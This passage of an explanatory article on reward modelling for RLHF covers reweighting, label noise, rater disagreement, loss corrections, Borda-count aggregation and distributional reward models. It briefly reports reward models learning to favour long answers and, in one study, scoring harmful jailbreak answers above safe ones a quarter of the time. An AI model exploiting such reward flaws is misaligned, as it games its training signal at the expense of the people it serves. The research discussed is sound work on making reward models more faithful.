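In the length example, reweighting the comparisons reverses the sign of the fitted weight on length. Raters prefer a 30-word response to a 20-word one 75% of the time, and a 50-word response to a 60-word one just as often. The starting policy writes a short response (20 or 30 words, equally often) three quarters of the time and a long one (50 or 60) otherwise. Ignoring pairs that mix short with long, there are nine short pairs for every long one, so the longer response wins 70% of comparisons and the fitted weight is 0.85 per ten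 words. Training on that reward makes the policy write long responses three quarters of the time. The multipliers are now 1/9 for short pairs and 9 for long ones, so the longer response wins 30% of the reweighted comparisons and the weight becomes −0.85. Further training on the original reward model would have kept moving the policy towards 60 words.

This correction reduces precision. By a standard formula, 1,000 pairs with those multipliers give about as much precision as 123 equally weighted pairs. For language models, the multipliers can be very large. If the current policy makes each token of two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the pair's multiplier is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest multiplier. One remedy is to flatten the multipliers by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the example's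 multipliers become 1/3 and 3, short and long pairs have equal influence, and the weight on length is 0. For a policy that writes long responses, a weight of 0 is still wrong, though better than 0.85.

Retraining after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers retrain only at intervals. In tests on summarization and chatbot data, the method did better than standard RLHF, DPO and two related methods. They don't claim that it always reaches the best policy.

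Unlike the bounds of Zhu and Han, this method is meant for cases where the model cannot represent the true reward. If some weights reproduced the true reward, they would fit both short and long pairs, and with enough data reweighting would only add noise.

Reweighting also can't add coverage. If u · Δᵢ is zero for every pair, it is still zero after multiplying by any weight, so reweighting the accuracy and length dataset without its 10 opposite pairs would leave the same question open. The method formally requires that the starting policy could have produced every response the current one does. Language models meet this requirement because they give every response some probability, but a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will not be in the dataset. Only new comparisons can add the missing coverage.

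## Random errors in preference labels

Good coverage helps little if the labels on the compared pairs are wrong. Researchers call labels noisy either because the labeler was nearly indifferent between the options or because the label is an error, and these two kinds of noise affect a reward model differently.

A rater who barely prefers A to B may honestly pick A in the morning and B in the afternoon. The Bradley-Terry model depends on this inconsistency because the probability that a rater picks A over B determines the size of the gap between their rewards.

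An error occurs when the rater prefers A but the dataset records B. The rater may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, or software may have stored the choice incorrectly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in the chat dataset UltraFeedback. The bug was found only through manual inspection, months after release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

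### What flips do to reward gaps

Let p be the probability that raters prefer A to B, and let the flip rate ε be the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the rater's preference. The dataset records a win for A if the rater prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the rater prefers B and a flip occurs:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

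Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the error rate ε is below 50% and the same for every label, the response that raters prefer wins most of its recorded comparisons. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% most of them favor the response that raters like less. The 2017 experiments that assumed a 10% chance of a random answer used this formula with ε = 5%, since half of all random answers match the preference by chance.

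The direction survives, but the gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink most. With 20% flips:

| True win probability | True reward gap | Observed win probability | Observed reward gap | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

However strong a preference is, the observed gap stays below log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

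Because of this uneven shrinkage, the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if the raters' preferences do. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, so A beats C 90% of the time. With 20% flips, the observed rates are 65%, 65% and 74%. The log-odds for the first two comparisons add up to 1.24, but the log-odds for A against C are 1.05, so no set of three scores reproduces all three rates. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores for neighbouring responses are 0.56 apart and predict rates of 64%, 64% and 75%.

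That compromise is close to the observed rates. Its excess loss is about 0.0004, so distinguishing the misfit from chance would take several thousand comparisons of the same three responses. The misfit is much larger for strong preferences. If each neighbouring pair has a 99% win probability, the observed rates are 79% for both neighbouring pairs and 80% for the best response against the worst, while the best fit predicts 72% and 87%.

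Uniform flips can also reverse the order of responses that raters never compared. Suppose accuracy adds 4.60 to a response's reward and each of two style features adds 1.39. Raters see only pairs that differ in one of the three. An accurate response with neither style feature should beat an inaccurate response with both by 4.60 − 2.77, a win probability of 86%. With 20% flips, the fitted weights are 1.35 for accuracy and 0.75 for each style feature, so the accurate response trails by 0.16 and its predicted win probability falls to 46%. The model still ranks every compared pair correctly, but the order of these two responses reverses because the weight on accuracy shrinks far more than the weights on style.

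### Errors that favour long answers

Flips that depend on the content of a response are worse. Let A be an accurate short answer and B an inaccurate long one, and let raters prefer A 70% of the time after a careful reading. Hurried raters who would have picked A pick B instead 40% of the time, because it looks more thorough, and they never make the opposite mistake. With separate flip rates for the two directions,

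$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon_A)\,p + \varepsilon_B\,(1-p) = 0.6\times 0.7 + 0 = 0.42$$

so B wins the majority of comparisons. In total, 28% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been independent of length, A would still have won 59% of the time.

More labels don't correct the mistake, because A's observed win rate centres on 42% however many there are. Its standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000. A reward model with a feature for length will also apply the mistake to other prompts, because it gives length the same weight on all of them.

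Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second, is easier to deal with. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which examines language models that act as raters, warns that this bias can skew the majority verdict even over repeated trials. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias if it is equally strong in each order. This doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

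*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work could also cause correlated errors. For instance, if tired raters skim, labels from the end of a shift could favour answers that look good at a glance.

### How often raters agree

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people pick their favoured response with the same probability a on each occasion, then

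$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.68, \qquad a = 0.80$$

The observed agreement rate would fit equally well with people who have an 80% preference and never make mistakes, or with people who are certain of their preference but make a mistake 20% of the time. Repeating a comparison can't distinguish these cases. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

Pairs in which one response is obviously better can distinguish random label flips from near-indifference, because raters have a clear preference on these pairs but their labels can still be flipped. As the probability p that a rater prefers the better response approaches 1, the probability that the label favors it approaches 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate. If raters pick the obviously better response 95% of the time, the flip rate on those pairs is about 5%. It could be higher on pairs that take more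 effort to read.

When raters can declare a tie, much of their disagreement turns out to be near-indifference. Annotators comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one declared a tie and the other had a preference. Forcing a choice would have turned many of those ties into nearly random labels.

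Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in numerical ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

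Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these responses aren't preferences at all. In a comparison, someone with no view who picks at random between two greetings gives each a 50% chance of winning, so the two should get equal rewards. It is a bigger problem when the answer follows the wording or the order of presentation, since a reward model may learn to reward those.

Wu asked 50 online participants to judge pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original raters 63% of the time. Wu takes the 63% to imply baseline noise of 10–15%, which looks low. If the researchers and raters each differed from a common answer independently and at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 25%, though this includes choices between responses they found almost equally good as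 well as errors.

On 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected on only 9% of those trials, so asking raters to review their own labels may catch few recording errors.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% pairwise agreement on judgments of persuasiveness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites 81% agreement among people comparing chatbot answers in a 2023 study. In 2022, labellers for GPT-3 agreed 72.6% of the time.

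Agreement depends heavily on how similar the responses are, so none of these figures is an error rate. Sun and colleagues calculate the effect for raters who pick the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true reward gap and β measures how discerning the rater is. They assume that the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Raters then pick the better response 67.5% of the time when β²s² is 1, and 84.3% of the time when it is 10. Because accuracy depends only on this product, doubling the spread of rewards improves the labels as much as doubling β.

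### Reward models trained on noisy labels

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its labels, then used the smaller models to select the best of many responses. In one version of the labels, the response that the large model scored higher always won. In the other, they drew each winner at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

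In both versions, the best quality that selection achieved, as scored by the large model, grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the two model sizes tested in both versions, this formula explained about 99% of the variation without noise and 95–96% with it. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy.

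This result is reassuring about near-indifference but is weak evidence about errors. Most of the changed labels were on pairs with small gaps, where choosing the worse response makes little difference. A pair with a 99% preference kept its 99% win probability, whereas uniform flips at a rate of 33.6% would have cut it to 66%. The noisy version could also fit the same formula well and still perform worse, by following a lower curve of the same shape.

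Wu tested uniform flips by swapping the labels on a random share of the training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. The results agree on accuracy, the usual measure, with 2024 work cited by Wu that found reward models robust to random flips below 30–40%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered an 86-million-parameter model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. Accuracy changes little because, at these rates, each training pair is still more likely to keep its original label than to have it swapped.

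Other measures changed more. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. With 30% swapped, it ordered 20% differently. Retraining on the same labels with a different random seed would probably reverse some pairs too. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% swapped, so the model seems to have relied more on length as the labels became less informative. With 50% swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses was no better than choosing at random.

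The average reward gap between chosen and rejected test responses halved at a flip rate of 16% in this model and 33% in a model with 2 billion parameters. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. The flip formula casts some doubt on this explanation. A model that reproduced every win probability would keep at most 1 − 2ε of its average gap, or about 35% at a flip rate of 33%, but the larger model kept half. It probably did not reproduce the win probabilities before or after the swaps, which is plausible after a single pass through the data.

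Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by the reward gap between the two responses. The models learned almost nothing when the pairs with the smallest gaps were swapped, but kept most of what they learned when the pairs with the largest gaps were swapped. This suggests that errors on close pairs do the most damage, but the test exaggerates the errors raters would make. Wu reversed every label in the group, while a rater with no preference would pick the worse response only half the time.

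Sun and colleagues varied the noise across more than 12,000 training runs, using existing reward models as simulated raters. They compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers that take each response separately and predict whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of that prediction serve as the reward. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classifiers held up better as the error rate rose to 38%, the highest rate tested.

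The simulated raters picked the better response with probability σ(βΔ), so the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right at every noise level, with all rewards multiplied by β. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from a wrong noise model and must come from how the two methods learn from limited data. The experiment doesn't show how they would compare under uniform flips, which do violate the Bradley-Terry model.

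They also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. The responses in such comparisons tend to differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes. But the simulated raters had a numerical score for every response. People may find it much harder to judge whether a recipe is better than an explanation of tax law, and they could make more mistakes.

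Random label noise can do more harm than systematic noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and shifted the grades systematically. Accuracy on the original RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise, while random label noise did more harm. The systematic shift may have done so little damage because it was unrelated to the responses' features, and so didn't teach the reward models to favour any feature wrongly.

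### Changing the loss

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. The loss becomes a mixture of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for its opposite:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

where Δr is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. This prevents a flexible model from pushing the gap towards infinity whenever a pair has only one label. With ε = 0.2, the best gap for a single label is 1.39, whether the label is right or wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) discusses a version of DPO called cDPO, which uses one fixed ε for the whole dataset.

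Smoothing shrinks the learned reward gap further instead of undoing the flips. For a pair with many labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted win probability equals ε + (1 − 2ε)p_obs, which is the flip formula applied a second time. A true gap of 2.20 shrinks to 1.05 because of the flips and then to 0.59 because of the smoothing. The preferred response still gets the higher reward, but the model underestimates strong preferences even more.

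A different loss removes the bias if the flip rate is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for DPO, and it applies equally to reward models. Write ℓ for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a rater prefers A, and the model gives A a 75% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.29 for the correct label and 1.39 for the flipped one. If labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 1.39)/0.6, or −0.08, for the correct label and 1.75 for the flipped one. Since the label is correct 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.29, which equals the ordinary loss without flips. This equality holds for any prediction because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

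So with enough labels and the right ε, the correction recovers the true win probability,

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and restores a gap of 1.05 to 2.20. The price is precision, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies sampling error as well. For a pair near 50%, keeping the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50% the formula divides by zero.

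The correction also requires an accurate flip rate. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels, and the formula returns 103%. No reward gap corresponds to a probability above 1, so training keeps widening the gap without limit. The same happens for any pair with a single label, since its observed win rate is 100%. Preventing this requires shared features, early stopping or a penalty on large weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, so a developer who picks a rate within that range could still be seriously wrong in either direction.

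Corrections that assume a single flip rate can backfire when errors depend on features. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons after flipping labels to favour shorter responses. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, which models noise explicitly, was less accurate than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, GAPO, doesn't model noise explicitly, but its accuracy fell more smoothly and remained higher than that of the other two.

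*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the flip rate vary between examples. This is more realistic, but a variable flip rate is hard to distinguish from the reward. If long answers win 62% of comparisons, raters may prefer them 62% of the time and make no errors, or they may prefer them half the time and sometimes pick the longer answer by mistake. The labels are the same in both cases, so the developer has to make an assumption or collect other evidence, such as more careful judgments of a few pairs.

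### Asking several raters

If each rater independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of three errs 10% of the time and a majority of five errs 6% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in studies where people and language models classified texts, replacing individual human labels with the majority label raised agreement with the language models by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed with each other 56% of the time, and a language model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time.

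Training a reward model on majority votes discards information about how close raters are to indifference. If each rater independently has a 75% chance of preferring one response, the majority prefers it 84% of the time with three raters and 90% with five. The fitted reward gap then rises from 1.10 to 1.69 and 2.16, respectively. Recording each vote separately avoids this inflation.

Repeated labels also use money that could pay for labels on new pairs. A budget of 30,000 labels can cover 10,000 pairs three times or 30,000 pairs once. When pairs share features, independent errors partly average out across pairs even without repeats, and the new pairs can add coverage. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset, which is enough to estimate how consistent raters are.

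Voting doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with human choices about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. All three favoured the response shown second. Errors in the human labels explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Even if 20% of the human labels were flipped, models with independent errors would agree only about 72% of the time. A vote among these three models would therefore remove fewer errors than calculated for independent raters.

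### Discarding doubtful labels

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used language models to compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences and kept only the pairs on which three verdicts were unanimous. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept pairs and 19 of the discarded ones, and it matched the language models' label for 24 (77.4%) and 11 (57.9%) of these, respectively. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance. Judged by the human consensus, almost a quarter of the labels on those 31 kept pairs were wrong.

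Keeping only the pairs on which three independent votes agree also changes the data the reward model learns from. Among the pairs kept, the odds that the label favors A over B are the original odds cubed, so every fitted reward gap triples. The filter keeps 97% of pairs with a 99% preference but only 25% of evenly split pairs. If subtle differences in quality occur mostly in close pairs, the filtered dataset covers them less.

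Some developers use a reward model as the filter. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model for role-playing chatbots on expert labels and used it to sort a larger pool of unlabelled response pairs. They added the reward gap between the two responses to a measure of how much more likely the language model was to write the better one. Pairs with a high total went into the training set unchanged. For pairs with a low total, they rewrote or replaced the rejected response to make it clearly worse. They report a 13% improvement over a standard Bradley-Terry model, but the whole method also changes the loss, so the contribution of filtering is unclear.

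This approach risks letting the first model's mistakes determine what the next model learns. If the first model overvalues length, it will tend to be most confident about pairs in which the longer response wins. Comparisons that depend on a feature it lacks will look doubtful, even though they are the ones that could correct it.

Discarding inconsistent raters instead of individual labels can also shift the results. In PluriHarms, people who rated more consistently than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They take the pattern as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room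 to be inconsistent. Consistency doesn't make the stricter raters right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

Filtering can also remove real minority preferences. Suppose 30% of raters reliably prefer the shorter of two answers. With one randomly chosen rater per pair, 30% of the labels record that preference. If a developer asks three raters and keeps only unanimous labels, the share falls to 0.3³/(0.3³ + 0.7³), or 7%. The original labels would look the same if everyone preferred the longer answer and 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because a rater with a stable preference would repeat the choice, while one who had made a random mistake would usually correct it.

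## Disagreement among raters and facts raters cannot see

Raters who firmly disagree with each other can produce the same labels as raters who are each unsure. Suppose A wins 70% of its recorded comparisons with B. Every rater might pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters might always pick A while the other 30% always pick B. With one label per rater, the data look the same. The fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in both cases, but in the second it doesn't match any rater's preferences. As with random errors, asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

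*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a preference label but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, the day of the week, and a record that only the rater can read, such as the child's weight in the medicine example. The definition also covers momentary lapses of judgment, so the random errors of the previous section are a special case.

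### Borda count

A reward model that cannot see the hidden context has to average over it somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats another candidate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,\bar p(y,z)\,\big]$$

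where z is a candidate drawn from the pool that supplies the comparisons and p̄ is the pooled win probability. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that is free to give each response any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its lowest, changing the reward of a single response y cannot lower it further. Setting that derivative to zero gives

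$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

so the model's average predicted win probability for y equals the actual average. The left side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of the reward for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

Borda count does not account for how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 unit of utility from getting B instead of A, and the other 40% lose 10 units. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, B wins 60% of the time, and its reward is higher than A's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But replacing A with B lowers average utility by 3.4 units, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

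Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic version in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps most customers slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

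Inconsistent raters can improve the result. If each rater in the 60/40 example follows the Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 from B pick it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. B then wins 44% of comparisons and gets the lower reward. Inconsistency no longer helps when both groups have strong preferences. If the majority gained 4 instead of 1, B would win 59% of comparisons, although choosing it would still lower average utility by 1.6.

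A better way of fitting the labels can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, orders some responses differently from their average utility in some population. Two responses are enough to show why. If the 40% lost only 1, consistent raters would give exactly the same labels, but average utility would rise by 0.2.

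Borda count agrees with average utility when each response's utility varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other responses. Ordinary slips of judgment may roughly meet this condition, but a response that badly hurts one group does not, because its utility varies far more than that of a harmless alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone, while one above 0.8 has utility 2a for half of the raters and 0 for the rest, so the average utility is always a. The learned scores closely followed Borda count instead, under which a divisive option at 0.9 ranks equal to a safe one at 0.4.

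It is a matter of judgment whether average utility is a better target than Borda count. Borda count is also a response's average percentile across the raters' individual rankings, so a rater cannot gain influence by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favours responses that nobody strongly objects to, which can be bland.

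### Why the other candidates matter

Because the Borda count averages over the pool, adding a candidate can change the order of the others. Take A and B again, with 60% of raters preferring B, and add A2, a slightly worse wording of A that everyone ranks just below it. B beats each of the others 60% of the time. A beats B 40% of the time and A2 every time, so its average is 70%, compared with 60% for B. If raters compare all pairs equally often, adding A2 moves A's fitted reward from 0.41 below B's to 0.31 above it, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

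*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a general version, showing that whenever no reward function reproduces the win probabilities exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which responses are sampled for comparison. This is a problem for language models because they produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split their influence. If A and A2 each get a quarter of the weight and B gets half, A's lead shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.1, but the order is still reversed. The correction is guaranteed to work only if win probabilities change gradually as responses change, and here a small change of wording decides every vote. The correction also depends on how the developer chooses to measure distance between responses.

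Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. B beats both A and A2, so it comes first. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

Raters who understand Borda count can also manipulate it. If the 60% who prefer B falsely report that A2 is better than A, A's average falls from 70% to 40% and B comes first again, even though B isn't in the pair they lied about.

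### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers response A to response B, Borda count gives A the higher reward, because A also beats any third response at least as often as B does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee, called Pareto optimality, can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and any other loss that can fall below its value for equal rewards and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected response's lead in reward grows.

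*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains the counterexample, which needs only two features, here called detail and accuracy, and two kinds of rater. In it, 75% of raters value both features equally, with weights (1, 1), and the other 25% dislike detail and do not care about accuracy, with weights (−1, 0). Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first group ranks them in that order and the second group in reverse, so raters split 75 to 25 on every pair. The best fit puts a reward gap of 0.76 between neighbouring responses. The first two responses differ by one unit of detail, and the second and third differ by one unit of detail and one of accuracy, so equal gaps mean a weight of 0.76 on detail and 0 on accuracy. Accuracy gets no weight because every rater who valued it already preferred the more detailed response, so the difference in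 accuracy changed no votes.

If we add a near-copy of each response, with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more accuracy, both groups prefer every copy to its original. But the weights fitted to all six responses are about 0.71 for detail and 0.09 for accuracy, so each copy scores about 0.005 below its original.

The weights can cause errors much larger than this gap of 0.005, because they also apply to responses that nobody compared. Adding one unit of detail to a response and removing two units of accuracy raises its reward by 0.54, though every rater would consider the response worse. If the copies differed from the originals ten times as much, the unanimous comparisons would change the weights enough to rank the copies and originals correctly.

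Giving unanimous comparisons extra weight in the loss can restore the order. In this example, counting each of them five times is enough. But the developer has to know which pairs are unanimous, which requires several labels per pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different algorithm for linear rewards. On both synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm contradicts unanimous and majority preferences less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit does.

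Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed the same failure in richer classes of reward model than linear heads. Two features can produce any set of reward gaps among three responses that do not lie on one line, so the fit respects unanimity. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* finds that limiting the size of the weights can lead to a violation of unanimity even in this case, with a single rater. The limit makes the fit favour comparisons with large feature differences over those with small ones.

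### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Anthropic's preference dataset contains hidden context by design. For half of the comparisons, raters picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole dataset doesn't receive the instruction as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how this affects the scoring of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

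They also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and gives A the win probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons. The wide distributions are meant to represent disagreement, not a shortage of data, so they shouldn't narrow as the dataset grows. A developer can then be cautious and rank each response by a low quantile of its distribution, a score that it has only a 1% chance of falling below.

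| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

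The ordinary model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, which supports the view that mixing objectives contributes to jailbreaks. Without caution, both distributional models preferred it more often than the ordinary one did. Caution cut the categorical model's rate by more than half without making it less accurate on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

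The predicted distributions can also reveal that the model's input lacks something that affects the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that lies between responses; the rest is the spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-deviation model, the share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's share also dropped, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Given this drop, a developer who didn't know about the two sets of instructions would have had a reason to look for them.

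Ranking by a low quantile suits this dataset because a helpful but harmful response should usually be avoided. It would be wrong in the college admissions example, where raters also disagree about the Pell Grant information, so the ranking would push that information down even further. A wide distribution shows that raters disagree, but not which side has more at stake.

### Telling disagreement apart from quality

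Comparisons alone don't fully determine the predicted means and deviations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every mean and every deviation doesn't change the result of the formula above. If all the means are equal, the formula predicts an even split on every pair, whatever the deviations are. In the paper's experiments, a model trained only on comparisons predicted means and deviations that were strongly correlated, so the deviations gave developers little information beyond the means.

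Their remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These are called anchors. If the two thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response passes them, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so raters disagree about it more. The anchors also fix the zero point, which comparisons do not determine.

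Fang and colleagues trained models based on Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. After training on one of these, HelpSteer3, the Bradley-Terry model scored 79.4% on the original RewardBench. The mean-and-deviation model scored 78.7% without anchors and between 79.9% and 83.8% with them. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one anchored model trained on another dataset, MultiPref, scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

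Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels in these tests from an existing Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 language models, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what those models learned about good answers rather than from a better account of disagreement. Using human anchor labels would be a cleaner test.

### Choices among three

The distributional models also assume that a rater's opinions of different responses are independent, but someone who likes one blunt answer probably likes others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparisons of pairs cannot determine these correlations, but that asking raters to pick the best of three responses can.

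Suppose raters split evenly on each pair of three responses, A, B and C. If raters' opinions of the three are independent, each response is the favourite of a third of the raters. If A and B are nearly identical in style and C is very different, half of the raters pick C and about a quarter each pick A and B. Three-way choices distinguish these two cases, although the pairwise win rates are 50% in both.

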